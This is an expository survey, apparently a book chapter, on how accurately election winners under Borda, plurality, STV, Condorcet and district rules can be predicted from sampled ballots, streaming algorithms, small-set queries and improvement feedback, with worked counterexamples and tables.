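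When n is odd, the proof uses two equal camps and one extra voter. The first camp ranks the candidates a, b, …, y, z and the second ranks them in reverse, so a and z get equal points from the two camps together, and so do b and y. The extra voter's ballot starts with a, y and ends with b, z, which puts a above z and y above b in the full count. A sample puts a above z only if its voters from the first camp, plus the extra voter if included, outnumber those from the second. It puts y above b only if its voters from the second camp, plus the extra voter if included, outnumber those from the first. Both happen only if the sample includes the extra voter and equally many voters from each camp, so no sample with an even number of ballots reproduces both results, however the pollster chooses the voters.

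The whole order is a demanding target, but under Borda even the winner can be out of reach. Take five voters, of whom two rank the candidates b, a, d, c, two rank them c, d, a, b, and one ranks them a, b, c, d. This is one case of a construction in Micha and Shah's appendix:

| Ballot left out | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| b, a, d, c | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| c, d, a, b | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
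| a, b, c, d | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Candidate a wins when all five ballots are counted, but counting any four of them does not make a the sole leader. If each pair of voters is replaced by 25,000 voters, the same is true of any 50,000 of the 50,001 ballots.

The theorem gives a probability of zero because it allows only scoring rules as predictors and counts a tie in the sample as a mistake. A pollster who picked an order at random, by contrast, would be right with probability at least 1/m!. In the table, candidate a is always among the leaders, and drawing lots between them would pick candidate a 45 per cent of the time. The sample is still close to useless for such a profile, which has a margin of one ballot.

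For plurality and veto, Micha and Shah show that no scoring rule predicts the result better than the rule itself. With m candidates, the worst-case chance of predicting the full order is above zero once the sample has m(m − 1)/2 ballots, but it can be tiny. Suppose nine of ten candidates have 0, 1, 2, … and 8 first places, and the tenth has all the others. To get the order right, a sample must contain all 36 ballots that put one of the nine first. A random half of the electorate has less than a 1 in 68 billion chance of containing them all. Yet if the electorate is large, almost any small sample identifies the winner. For all k-approval rules, the chance of finding the winner is above zero in every profile once the sample has as many ballots as each voter has approvals.

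### Typical profiles instead of the worst

The results are very different when the profile comes from a known distribution. Micha and Shah start with two candidates, a and b, and voters who each independently prefer a with a known probability p above ½. Even if every ballot in the sample favours b, the sample gives no information about the remaining voters, since p is known. The pollster only has to work out whether candidate a will probably have a majority once the remaining votes are included.

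Suppose there are 1,001 voters and the only ballot sampled is for b. Then a needs 501 of the other 1,000 votes, and is still the better prediction for almost any p above ½. After 250 ballots for b, a needs 501 of the remaining 751, so p has to be above about two thirds for a to remain the better prediction. After 500, a needs every remaining vote, and p has to be about 99.9 per cent. Micha and Shah prove bounds on these thresholds for general n, which place the threshold between 60 and 80 per cent when the sample is a quarter of the electorate.

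Their experiments use 1,000 voters, five candidates and a million random profiles from each of two distributions. In one, all 120 rankings are equally likely. The other is a Mallows model, in which rankings scatter around a central one. The model orders each pair of candidates as in the central ranking with probability ¾, then discards any set of comparisons that is not transitive. They use each of eight rules, including Borda, Copeland, plurality and STV, to predict the full order produced by each of the others.

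Under the Mallows model, the best of the eight predictors predicted every rule's order with at least 98 per cent accuracy from 30 ballots. When all rankings were equally likely, accuracy with 30 ballots never exceeded 4 per cent. With 500 ballots, half the electorate, it reached at most 15.7 per cent, when Borda was used to predict Copeland's order. All five candidates have the same expected score when rankings are equally likely, so their order depends on chance differences among the 1,000 voters, and a sample includes only some of those voters.

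Sampled ballots sometimes predict a rule's result better when they are scored with a different rule. With 50 ballots from the Mallows model, plurality predicted its own order 40 per cent of the time, while Borda predicted plurality's order 99.6 per cent of the time. The two weakest candidates in this model get about 2.5 and 0.8 per cent of first places, or roughly one ballot and half a ballot in such a sample, so they often tie under plurality. Borda separates them easily because it uses every place on the ballot. Its advantage depends on the candidates with more first places also doing better lower down, as they do in this model. In the example with 40, 35 and 25 voters, where a wins under plurality but comes last under Borda, a large sample of Borda scores would give the wrong plurality winner almost every time.

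### Little memory is not the same as few voters

A website that ranks restaurants by its users' votes receives every vote but may not have room to store them all. Bhattacharyya and Dey (2015), in *Fishing out Winners from Vote Streams*, study algorithms that read the votes once, in any order, and determine a winner using as little memory as possible. They find that determining the exact winner requires storing essentially all the votes.

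Under plurality, that means storing the complete tally. Suppose two different tallies of the same number of votes left the memory in the same state. Some candidate x has more votes in the first tally than in the second, and some candidate y has fewer. Later votes can then put x and y far ahead of the other candidates and so close to each other that x wins if they are added to the first tally and y wins if they are added to the second. Since the algorithm cannot distinguish the two cases, it gets one of them wrong. An algorithm that is always right therefore needs a separate memory state for every possible tally, and Bhattacharyya and Dey prove that randomisation does not help much. With five candidates the tally takes little memory, since five 20-bit counters can handle a million votes. Memory becomes a problem when there are nearly as many candidates as voters, as in some online forums.

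Much less memory is enough to find an ε-winner, a candidate who could win if at most εn votes changed. The true winner always qualifies, and when the margin is above εn nobody else does. For plurality, Bhattacharyya and Dey need memory of order

min{(1/ε) log m, m log(1/ε)} + log log n

bits when δ is fixed. Their algorithm samples the stream and then counts approximately, with a method that Misra and Gries devised. Imagine it with 100 counters. A vote for a candidate who has a counter adds one to it, and a vote for a new candidate takes a free counter. If none is free, the algorithm subtracts one from all 100 and discards the new vote. Each such step cancels 101 votes, so it happens at most once per 101 votes, and no candidate's count is too low by more than about 1 per cent of the total.

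The log log n term comes from the sampling. To keep a vote with a probability of about one in a billion, the algorithm tosses a coin 30 times and keeps the vote if every toss is heads. It only has to store the number of tosses so far, which takes five bits. For Borda and other scoring rules, the memory grows roughly like m. For maximin, Copeland and Bucklin, it grows like m², unless storing the sampled ballots takes less space.

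None of this reduces the number of people who must vote before anyone knows the exact winner. In a two-candidate race with a million voters, a single 21-bit counter holds the exact lead, but only after all million votes have come in.

### Estimating the margin first

A pollster who does not know the margin could try to estimate it from a first sample and then decide how many more voters to ask. Dey and Narahari (2018), in *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling*, give methods for this. Under plurality, the margin is half the winner's lead, so half the lead in the sample is a natural estimate. They prove that (12/ε²) ln(2/δ) ballots put it within εn of the true margin with probability at least 1 − δ. An error of at most 10 per cent of voters at 99 per cent confidence takes 6,358 ballots. (The figure of 3,600 in their own example is what the formula gives at 90 per cent.)

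Under a general scoring rule, the lead determines the margin less precisely. One changed ballot can reduce the winner's lead by as much as the value of two first places, but sometimes by only one. If w leads by the value of 3,000 first places, the margin is therefore between about 1,500 and 3,000 ballots. Dey and Narahari estimate the margin by dividing the lead by 1.5, which gives 2,000 here. This estimate is off by at most about a third of the true margin, plus the sampling error. They get the same precision for maximin in polynomial time, although computing its exact margin is NP-hard even when every ballot is known. For Copeland, the estimate can be off by nearly the whole margin when there are many candidates.

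The obstacle is the sampling error, which can be as large as εn. Dey and Narahari show that every method needs on the order of 1/ε² ballots to keep the error within that limit, because a method that used fewer could tell an even split from a small lead with fewer ballots than that task requires. If the sample size does not depend on n, the error cannot shrink towards zero as a share of the electorate. If the first sample puts the margin at 4 per cent, give or take 10 points, the pollster still does not know how large the second sample has to be.

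### Sampling until the lead is clear

A simpler approach is to keep sampling until the winner is clear. *Query-efficient winner prediction in district-based elections* (De, Kar and Sanyal, 2026) describes such a method for plurality. The method first estimates every candidate's vote share to within a large tolerance γ. If the leader's margin is too small relative to γ, it halves γ, samples more ballots and checks again.

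If all the shares are accurate to within γ, a candidate who leads by more than 2γ in the sample also leads in the electorate. To keep the total chance of error at 5 per cent, the pollster can allow 2.5 per cent in the first round, 1.25 in the second, and so on. With the sample sizes that the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives for any number of candidates, the rounds look like this:

| Round | Tolerance γ (points) | Ballots so far | Stop if the lead exceeds (points) |
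|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 36 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 163 | 50 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 739 | 25 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 3,309 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 3.125 | 14,653 | 6.25 |
| 6 | 1.5625 | 64,289 | 3.125 |

If the true lead is ten points, the method usually stops in the fifth round, with 14,653 ballots. That is about five times the 2,952 that are enough when the pollster knows in advance that the margin is at least 5 per cent. A 60-point lead takes only a few hundred ballots. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the number of ballots grows with the inverse square of the true margin, as it does when the margin is known.

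In an exact tie, the method has at least a 95 per cent chance of never stopping before a full count. Any reliable method has to behave similarly. If a method often stopped early in a tie, it would stop early just as often in elections decided by a single vote, and when it did, it would name the wrong candidate about half the time.

### Checking after every voter

A pollster using the halving method checks the lead only a few times, because each check is another chance of error. With e-values, the pollster can check after every voter. An e-value is a nonnegative quantity whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis.

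To test the hypothesis that a is not ahead of b, the pollster multiplies the money by 1.1 for each vote for a and by 0.9 for each vote for b. If a has at most half the votes, the money does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting amount is then at most one in 20, no matter how long the betting continues. The pollster can stop when the money reaches that level and declare a ahead with 95 per cent confidence. If a has 55 per cent of the votes, this takes about 600 voters on average. If a has 70 per cent, it takes about 85, or about 36 with a larger bet that uses factors of 1.4 and 0.6. The best bet depends on a's true share, which the pollster does not know.

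In *Optimal Posterior E-values with Non-Convex Parameter Sets with Applications to Voting Systems*, Tuynman and Mathieu (2026) develop bets of this kind for elections with more candidates. They use pairwise comparisons to learn about the unknown preference matrix, which lists the share of voters who prefer i to j for every pair of candidates. They test whether a given candidate is the Condorcet winner, the Borda winner or the winner under Schulze's rule. Schulze's rule compares two candidates through chains of pairwise contests, where a chain is as strong as its weakest contest, and elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Their method starts with a prior distribution over preference matrices, updates it after every round of comparisons, and places the bet that does best on average under the updated distribution.

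The difficulty depends on the voting rule. The matrices that make a given candidate the Borda winner form a convex set, which allows a simpler e-value that builds on work by Turner and Grünwald and is much faster to compute. This e-value performed about as well as the new one in Tuynman and Mathieu's simulations. Under Schulze's rule the set is not convex, and the winner depends on the order of the pairwise shares. There are 48 possible orders for three candidates and 46,080 for four, so Tuynman and Mathieu test Schulze's rule only with three candidates.

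They also simulated a poll on the 2022 French presidential election, using a survey in which 2,287 voters had compared the 12 candidates. They weighted the answers to match the official result and tested, for each candidate, the hypothesis that he or she was the Borda winner. In each round they drew one comparison for every pair of candidates, except pairs in which both had already been eliminated. After 171 voters and 4,721 comparisons, the only candidate left was Yannick Jadot, the Borda winner in the full data. Testing 12 hypotheses does not raise the risk of a wrong answer above 5 per cent, because the answer is wrong only if the true winner is eliminated, and each test has at most a 5 per cent chance of rejecting a true hypothesis.

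Tuynman and Mathieu contrast the 171 voters with the 7,321 whom Ipsos surveyed before the election. But their voters answered an average of about 28 questions each, and the Ipsos polls were not designed to find a Borda winner. The number of voters in such a test also varies from run to run. If the test continues until there is enough evidence for or against its hypothesis, the number of voters has no guaranteed upper limit, and the test can take very long in a near-tie.

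### Two margins in a district election

When districts decide an election, a pollster may not know the winner's lead in districts won or the margin within each district. Suppose two candidates compete in districts with equal, odd numbers of voters. De and colleagues note, based on earlier results, that if no margin is guaranteed, any method that errs at most a third of the time must poll a fixed proportion of the whole electorate in the worst case.

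Dey and colleagues gave a method for two candidates that works without knowing the margin in advance. It samples districts and ballots within them. If one candidate has a clear lead in clearly more than half the sampled districts, it stops. Otherwise, it divides its tolerance by three and starts again. If no district is more than a constant factor larger than the average, the method uses about 1/ε⁴ ballots, ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is the true margin as a fraction of all voters. This is the same order as their bound for a known margin.

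For districts of arbitrary size, the bound without a known margin rises to about 1/ε⁶ ballots. The districts that matter have margins of at least about ε times the population of an average district. In a district 1/ε times the average size, such a margin is a fraction ε² of the local voters, and detecting it takes about 1/ε⁴ ballots. Even larger districts are too few to affect the result. Sampling about 1/ε² districts therefore takes about 1/ε⁶ ballots in total.

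In October 2026, De and colleagues reduced this to about 1/ε², for districts of any size and any number of candidates, again without a known margin. Their improvement comes from the fact that the two margins cannot both be small. If the winner takes barely more than half the districts, the wins must be comfortable, because otherwise changing a few ballots in a few districts would reverse the result. If the wins are narrow, there must be many of them. Here are three elections between two candidates with equal districts, all with an overall margin of 1 per cent. The numbers leave out constant and logarithmic factors:

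| Districts won | Margin in each, share of its voters | Districts to sample | Ballots in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 50% | 2,500 | 4 | 10,000 |
| 60% | 10% | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 2% | 4 | 2,500 | 10,000 |

A plan that fixes the number of districts and the number of ballots per district in advance must work for both the first election and the last, so it samples 2,500 ballots in each of 2,500 districts, or 6.25 million ballots in total. A plan tailored to the particular election needs 10,000 ballots.

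To show that some such plan always exists, suppose the winner holds αk more than half of the k districts. List the αk or so of the winner's districts that take the fewest ballots to overturn, in decreasing order of ballots needed. Overturning them all must take at least εn ballots. If the i-th district on the list always took less than about εn/(i log k) ballots, the total would be less than εn, because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows only logarithmically. So for some i, the first i districts on the list each have at least that margin, as do the winner's districts outside the list, which take at least as many ballots to overturn. The winner therefore has i districts more than half with a margin large enough for the sampling plan. A more careful version of the argument replaces log k with log(1/ε) when there are many districts.

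The pollster does not know which plan fits, but if the number of extra districts doubles each time, there are only about log(1/ε) plans to try. A wrong guess does no harm, because the pollster names a winner only when the sampled ballots give clear evidence that a candidate has won more than half the districts. Otherwise, the pollster moves on to the next plan.

Unequal district sizes add little to the required sample. De and colleagues group districts by size so that populations within a group differ by at most a factor of two, except in the group containing every district of up to average size. There can be only about a quarter as many districts at four times the average size. An error in a given share of them affects fewer districts overall, so a sample one sixteenth as large is enough. But a given number of votes is a quarter as large a share of each district, so detecting it takes 16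 times as many ballots, and the two effects cancel.

With three or more candidates, the winner may have far fewer than half the districts, so the method compares candidates in pairs. For a possible winner w and a rival z, it estimates how many districts w holds safely, and how many z either holds or could take by changing a small number of votes. If the first number is larger, w has won more districts than z. De and colleagues prove that the true winner passes this test against every rival for some threshold of "safely". Making the estimates accurate for all m candidates at once multiplies the number of ballots needed by about log m. For a fixed number of candidates and fixed δ, the total number of ballots is within logarithmic factors of the 1/ε² required even for a single district with two candidates.

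## What exact statistics about small sets of candidates cannot reveal

Here are two electorates of four voters each:

| | Rankings | First places |
|---|---|---|
| First electorate | a, b, c; a, c, b; b, c, a; c, b, a | a 2, b 1, c 1 |
| Second electorate | b, a, c; b, c, a; a, c, b; c, a, b | b 2, a 1, c 1 |

Under plurality, a wins the first election and b wins the second. But every head-to-head contest is a 2–2 tie in both elections, so someone who knew all the pairwise results exactly could not tell them apart.

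With three candidates, a question about two of them leaves out a third of the field. But Halpern and colleagues prove that even with ten candidates, exact statistics on how voters rank every set of nine do not always show who has the most first places.

### Questions of limited size

Voters may need questions about small sets of candidates even when only a few candidates are running. Halpern and colleagues cite experiments in which voters who faced six candidates instead of three put less effort into learning the candidates' positions and relied more on rules of thumb.

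In this model, an algorithm learns exact shares through t-queries, each about at most t candidates. It can make any number of queries, use earlier answers to choose the next set of candidates, and make random choices before outputting one candidate. A voting rule is computable with t-queries if some such algorithm outputs a winner in every profile. The model puts no limit on computing time, so "computable" here means only that the queries provide enough information to find a winner.

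A rule is not computable with t-queries if two profiles give the same answers to all t-queries but have no winner in common. Borda, Copeland, maximin, Kemeny's rule and Schulze's rule use only pairwise shares, so they are computable with t = 2. Examples with three candidates show that plurality and STV are not, but these examples don't settle whether larger sets would be enough.

### A pair whose order depends on a count

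Halpern and colleagues construct two populations that differ only in a detail that disappears when any candidate is left out. Pick two candidates, a and b, and generate each ballot in three steps:

1. Toss a fair coin for each of the other m − 2 candidates. Heads puts the candidate above a and b, and tails puts the candidate below them.
2. Shuffle the candidates above the pair, and shuffle those below it.
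3. Place a and b next to each other between the two groups. If the number of candidates above them is even, a goes ahead of b. If it is odd, b goes ahead of a.

The second population follows the same steps, except that b goes ahead when the number is even and a when it is odd. With four candidates, eight voters are enough to represent each population:

| Candidates above the pair | First population | Second population |
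|---|---|---|
| None | a, b, c, d; a, b, d, c | b, a, c, d; b, a, d, c |
| c | c, b, a, d (two voters) | c, a, b, d (two voters) |
| d | d, b, a, c (two voters) | d, a, b, c (two voters) |
| c and d | c, d, a, b; d, c, a, b | c, d, b, a; d, c, b, a |

A query that leaves out a or b cannot show their order, which is the only difference between the two populations. A query that leaves out c still shows which of the other candidates are above the pair, but not whether the total number above it is even or odd, because c is above the pair half the time however the others are arranged. So for every visible arrangement of the other candidates, a is ahead of b on exactly half the ballots in both populations. In the table, the query {a, b, d} returns the orders a, b, d; b, a, d; d, a, b; and d, b, a with two voters each in both populations.

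The two populations do differ in first places. Either a or b tops a ballot only when the number of candidates above the pair is zero, which is even. In the first population, a therefore has a share 1/2ᵐ⁻² of first places and b has none. In the second, these shares are swapped.

Neither a nor b wins in the table, since c and d have three first places each and the better of a and b has two. But we can add the same four voters to both populations, two who rank the candidates a, c, d, b and two who rank them b, c, d, a. Every query still has the same answer in both populations, but a now wins the first and b wins the second, each with four first places. So exact rankings of every three candidates do not reveal whether a or b has won.

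### A profile for every candidate

Two such profiles show that no algorithm can guarantee being right more than half the time. To lower this bound to 1/m, Halpern and colleagues build one profile for each candidate. To generate each ballot in candidate w's profile, they first assign the candidates at random to the roles of a, b and the others, then follow the three steps above. If w gets the role of b, who never comes first, they reverse the third step, which gives w the places that a would have had.

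Without that exception, all rankings would be equally common. The exception gives w more first places than anyone else, but any query that leaves out a candidate has the same answer under both versions of the third step. The answer to every query about fewer than m candidates is therefore that all orders are equally common, in each of the m profiles. With three candidates, the procedure produces the two electorates at the start of this section and a third (c, a, b; c, b, a; a, b, c; b, a, c) that c wins.

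Since an algorithm gets the same answers in all m profiles, its chance of naming any given candidate is the same in all of them. These chances add up to 1, so the algorithm names some candidate with probability at most 1/m. In the profile where that candidate wins, the algorithm is right with at most that probability. Picking a candidate uniformly at random, without any queries, does equally well. The result holds for every t below m and any number of queries, so it also applies to surveys that only estimate the answers.

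### STV and the circle of candidates

The same limit applies to STV. Start with three voters who rank a, c, b; b, a, c; and c, b, a, so that each candidate has one first place. Then add two voters with exactly opposite rankings, who cancel out in every head-to-head contest:

| Added voters | First places (a, b, c) | Eliminated first | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, a, c and c, a, b | 1, 2, 2 | a | c beats b 3–2 |
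| a, b, c and c, b, a | 2, 1, 2 | b | a beats c 3–2 |
| a, c, b and b, c, a | 2, 2, 1 | c | b beats a 3–2 |

In all three electorates, b beats a, c beats b and a beats c, each by 3–2. Pairwise shares therefore don't help identify which of the three candidates won under STV.

Halpern and colleagues extend this to any number of candidates by arranging them in a circle. They draw most ballots at random from the rankings in which the last-place candidate comes right after the first-place candidate on the circle. They take the rest, a small share such as 1/m², from a profile in which one chosen candidate has the fewest first places. The previous construction, changed to give the chosen candidate the fewest first places instead of the most, produces such a profile for each candidate. Queries about fewer than m candidates give the same answers for all these profiles.

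All candidates have equally many first places in the large group, so the small group decides who is eliminated first. The voters in the large group who ranked that candidate first all rank the next candidate on the circle last. The next candidate therefore gets none of their ballots, falls behind the others by more than the small group can make up, and is eliminated. Eliminations continue around the circle in this way until only the candidate just before the first one eliminated is left. A few ballots thus determine the whole sequence, and the permitted queries cannot reveal it.

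### The scoring rules that remain

Some scoring rules are computable from small sets, and Bentert and Skowron had already found which. Suppose we know, for every set of t candidates that includes x, how often x comes k-th in that set, and we add up these numbers. A ballot with x in place j counts once for every set that consists of x, k − 1 of the j − 1 candidates above x, and t − k of the m − j candidates below. Writing C(n, r) for the number of ways to choose r things from n, the ballot counts

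C(j − 1, k − 1) × C(m − j, t − k)

times. Let α(k) be the list of these numbers for places j = 1 to m. The total is then x's score under the scoring rule that awards α(k) points. By combining these totals, we can compute the scores under any rule whose points have the form x₁α(1) + … + xₜα(t), for any numbers x₁ to xₜ.

In Bentert and Skowron's setting, each sampled voter ranks one random set, and the estimated scores are correct on average. They also showed that their algorithm can estimate only Borda scores, or rescaled versions of them, when each voter ranks a pair. Halpern and colleagues proved that if a rule's points are not a combination of the α(k), no algorithm that uses t-queries can guarantee naming the winner with probability above 1/m, even with exact access.

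With three candidates and t = 2, the two lists are

- α(1) = (2, 1, 0)
- α(2) = (0, 1, 2)

In every combination of these, second place is worth exactly the average of first and third. Borda is therefore the only computable rule, apart from its reverse and the trivial rule that gives every place the same points. With four candidates and t = 3, the lists are

- α(1) = (3, 1, 0, 0)
- α(2) = (0, 2, 2, 0)
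- α(3) = (0, 0, 1, 3)

Borda is again among the combinations, since (3, 2, 1, 0) is α(1) plus half of α(2). It is computable for every t from 2 upwards, as we can see by giving x one point for each rival it beats in each set of t candidates. A rival ranked below x on a ballot shares C(m − 2, t − 2) of these sets with x, so x's total from that ballot is its Borda points times C(m − 2, t − 2).

Each entry of α(k) is a polynomial in the ballot position j of degree t − 1, and the t lists are linearly independent, so their linear combinations are exactly the polynomials of degree t − 1 or less. This gives a quicker test: a scoring rule is computable with t-queries if and only if its points follow such a polynomial. Pairs allow only points that fall or rise in equal steps. Sets of three also allow quadratic points such as 9, 4, 1, 0, and each further candidate raises the permitted degree by one.

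When t = m − 1, this comes down to a single equation. With four candidates it is α₁ − 3α₂ + 3α₃ − α₄ = 0, where αⱼ stands for the points for place j:

| Rule for four candidates | Points | α₁ − 3α₂ + 3α₃ − α₄ | Computable from sets of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | No |
| 2-approval | 1, 1, 0, 0 | −2 | No |
| Veto | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | No |
| Borda | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0 | Yes |
| First places within sets of three | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | Yes |
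| Squares | 9, 4, 1, 0 | 0 | Yes |

For m candidates, the multipliers are the binomial coefficients C(m − 1, 0), C(m − 1, 1) and so on, with alternating signs. For k-approval, the sum equals C(m − 2, k − 1) or its negative. Neither is zero when k is between 1 and m − 1, so no k-approval rule can be computed from queries that each leave out at least one candidate.

A pollster who is free to choose the rule could still come close to plurality. With ten candidates and queries about nine at a time, the pollster can compute the rule that gives nine points for first place, one for second and none for any lower place.

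Halpern and colleagues prove the negative half by counting dimensions. They take the even-or-odd construction for t + 1 candidates and insert it as a block into a fixed order of the others, at any of m − t heights. Swapping a and b in any of these profiles changes no answer to a t-query. Suppose that a rule outside the permitted class gave a and b equal scores in all of them. Its points and the t lists α(k) would then be t + 1 independent vectors, each orthogonal to the m − t independent vectors that record how often a occupies each place minus how often b does. Together these would be m + 1 independent vectors, which is impossible in a space of m dimensions. So a and b must have different scores in at least one of the profiles, and assigning the roles at random then gives the limit of 1/m as before.

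A rule can be computable and still need a large sample to estimate. Bentert and Skowron give an example with 21 candidates in which each voter compares one random pair. They say that about 72,000 voters are enough to estimate the winner's Borda score to within 1 per cent with a probability of 99.9 per cent. This is far too low, because only about two voters in 21 are asked about any given candidate, or about 6,900 of the 72,000. If the winner beats a random rival on half the ballots, the lowest figure possible for a Borda winner, the estimate misses by 1 per cent or more about 40 per cent of the time. By the normal approximation, the survey needs about 1.1 million voters in that case, and the formula in their theorem guarantees the result only from about 9.6 million.

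### What "worst case" means

All these impossibility results are worst-case results. They show that every algorithm does no better than a random guess on at least one profile. They do not show how often such profiles occur, and in many elections even pairwise shares are enough to determine the plurality winner. For example, suppose there are ten candidates, and each of a's nine rivals is ranked above a on at most 5 per cent of ballots. Then at most 45 per cent of ballots rank anyone above a, so a has at least 55 per cent of first places and wins under both plurality and STV.

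The limit of 1/m is the same for every t below m, but larger queries leave much less hidden. Take ten candidates, and suppose every permitted query shows all orders to be equally common. If all ten-candidate rankings really were equally common, each candidate would have 10 per cent of first places. The answers are also consistent with other profiles, in which one candidate has more:

| Candidates per query | Largest possible share of first places |
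|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 28.6% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10.08% |

In the extreme case for pairs, one of ten candidates is first on half the ballots and last on the other half, while the other nine are in random order. That candidate leads by more than 44 points under plurality, even though every pairwise contest is an exact tie. In the extreme case for sets of three, the candidate is first on two sevenths of the ballots, seventh on half, and eighth on the rest.

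Exact statistics about every set of nine of the ten candidates nearly determine each candidate's share of first places. If two profiles agree on every set of m − 1 candidates, then by the characterisation of scoring rules, the differences between a candidate's shares of first, second and later places in the two profiles must be proportional to the alternating binomial coefficients in the test above. The absolute values of those coefficients add up to 2ᵐ⁻¹, while those of the differences add up to at most 2. A candidate's share of first places can therefore differ by at most 1/2ᵐ⁻², which the even-or-odd construction attains. For ten candidates this is 0.39 percentage points, so the exact answers are always enough to identify a plurality winner who leads by more than 0.78 points. Detecting a lead that small from a sample would take tens of thousands of full ballots.

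For plurality with many candidates, the impossibility result is a serious obstacle when queries cover two or three candidates, but it has almost no practical importance when they cover all but one.

### Asking for something slightly better

Asking voters a different kind of question changes which voting rules can be computed. *Computing Voting Rules with Improvement Feedback* (Micha and Varsamis, 2025) studies voters who improve on a suggestion, such as a user who edits a language model's draft or corrects a robot's movements. A voter who is asked about candidate x names a candidate at most r places higher in their own ranking, or x itself if x is their favourite. All voters have the same probabilities of moving up one place, two places and so on, and the algorithm knows exactly how often voters name each candidate when asked about each of the others.

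Plurality is now easy to compute, because the share of voters who answer x when asked about x is x's share of first places. Counting how often voters name x when asked about each of the other candidates gives a second scoring rule. If r = 1, this is the veto rule, because voters always name the candidate directly above the one they are asked about, so each voter names every candidate exactly once except the one they rank last. If r = 2 and both places are equally likely, the points are 1.5 for first place, ½ for second-last, 0 for last, and 1 for every place in between.

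Micha and Varsamis prove that these two rules and their combinations are the only computable scoring rules when there are at least six candidates and r is at most m/2 − 2. For every other scoring rule, no algorithm can guarantee more than a 1/m chance of finding the winner. If all the places within reach are equally likely, this holds for every r, and Borda is not computable.

Condorcet winners, which pairwise shares always reveal, are also out of reach. Here is an example with ten candidates and r = 1. Suppose candidate w is first on 10 per cent of ballots, second on 80 per cent and last on 10 per cent, and the other nine are in random order:

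- When asked about w, 10 per cent of voters answer w. The other 90 per cent name whoever is directly above w, which is each of the nine rivals equally often, or 10 per cent each.
- When asked about a rival x, 10 per cent answer x, because the rivals share the remaining 90 per cent of first places equally. Another 10 per cent have x directly below w and answer w. The other eight rivals again get 10 per cent each.

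Whichever candidate voters are asked about, 10 per cent of them name each candidate. The answers would be the same if any of the other nine were in w's position, so they don't reveal which candidate is w, even though w beats every rival by 81 per cent to 19. The answers show how often one candidate is directly above another, but not how high on the ballot the pair appears.

Micha and Varsamis prove the same limit of 1/m on the probability of finding the Condorcet winner when all places within reach are equally likely and there are at least 13 candidates. For other probabilities, they prove it when there are at least six candidates and r is at most m/2 − 2, except when the points from counting how often a candidate is named fall in equal steps from second place down. Borda scores can then be computed by adding a multiple of the plurality scores. A Condorcet winner always has an above-average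 Borda score, so an algorithm can rule out at least one candidate and do slightly better than 1/m by guessing among the rest. Even then, no deterministic algorithm always finds the Condorcet winner if r is at most m − 4.

Pairwise shares determine the Borda and Condorcet winners but not the plurality winner, which can be found from improvements. Improvements do not, in general, determine the other two winners. Micha and Varsamis suggest that future work combine improvements with pairwise comparisons or partial rankings. With three candidates, pairwise shares and shares of first places together determine the entire profile, so a survey that collected both would be enough to apply any voting rule.

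### Simulations that favour the weaker question

In theory, pairwise comparisons should be the better way to find a Borda or Copeland winner. Micha and Varsamis tested this with 20 candidates and between 50 and 1,000 simulated voters, each of whom answered one random question. In one version, the voter compared a random pair. In the other, the voter was given a random candidate x and named a candidate y ranked up to five places higher, or x itself if x was their top choice. Micha and Varsamis counted an answer of y as one win for y over x, and an answer of x as 19 wins for x, one over each other candidate.

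They used all these comparisons to pick a Borda winner and a Copeland winner. They then divided the picked candidate's true score by the highest true score and averaged this ratio over 500 trials for each setting.

Which question worked better depended on the model used to generate the rankings. Pairwise comparisons and improvements did equally well when all rankings were equally likely. This is weak evidence that they are equally good, because the candidates' true scores then differ only by chance. With 1,000 voters, a candidate picked at random would already have about 96 per cent of the best Borda score. Pairwise comparisons did better under the Plackett–Luce model, in which each voter fills the places from the top down and the chance of picking a candidate is proportional to that candidate's utility. Improvements did better under a Mallows model, in which rankings scatter around a central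 one, even though improvements are not enough to compute either rule in the worst case.

Micha and Varsamis explain this by the link between the rules. In their Mallows model, the Borda and Copeland winners are usually also the plurality winner, whom improvements identify well. The central favourite is first on about two thirds of ballots, so about two thirds of the voters asked about this candidate supply 19 comparisons in its favour. Such answers are much rarer under their Plackett–Luce model, where the strongest candidate typically tops only about one ballot in ten. The advantage under Mallows therefore comes partly from how many comparisons a single answer can supply.

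It also depends on the plurality winner being the right candidate. As the number of voters grows, random pairwise comparisons converge on the true pairwise shares. The comparisons derived from improvements converge on different values, because voters name only candidates close to the one they are asked about. In the Mallows model, these distorted shares still identify the right winner. In the ten-candidate example above, they would show only ties, even though w beats every rival by 62 points.

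In the impact statement of *Computing Voting Rules with Improvement Feedback*, Micha and Varsamis warn against dismissing improvement feedback on the basis of their theorems, because feedback that fails in the worst case can still produce useful results.

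## Counting questions: exact answers compared with sampled voters

Exact pairwise shares determine both the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner, but the Condorcet winner can take far fewer questions to find. With 16 candidates, and so 120 pairs, 26 well-chosen pair queries are always enough to find the Condorcet winner or show that there is none, while finding the Borda winner can require all 120.

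### A knockout and a final check

A knockout tournament can find a Condorcet winner. Each query compares two candidates, and the one the majority prefers advances to the next round. A Condorcet winner beats every other candidate, so if there is one, it survives. Each query eliminates one candidate, so 16 candidates take 15 queries. The survivor has beaten four opponents, and 11 more queries compare it with the others. If it wins all of these, it is the Condorcet winner. If not, there is none, because every other candidate has already lost to someone.

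For m candidates, the knockout takes m − 1 queries and the check takes at most m − 1 − ⌊log₂ m⌋, for a total of at most 2m − ⌊log₂ m⌋ − 2. *A note on the query complexity of the Condorcet winner problem* (Procaccia, 2008) shows that no method can do better in the worst case. *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (Dey, 2018) points out that Balasubramanian, Raman and Srinivasaragavan had already found this result in 1997.

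If the pollster knows in advance that a Condorcet winner exists, the knockout alone is enough. Its 15 queries are also the minimum. Any candidate who has not yet lost could still be the winner, and a query that doesn't end in a tie rules out at most one candidate.

### Why Borda needs every pair

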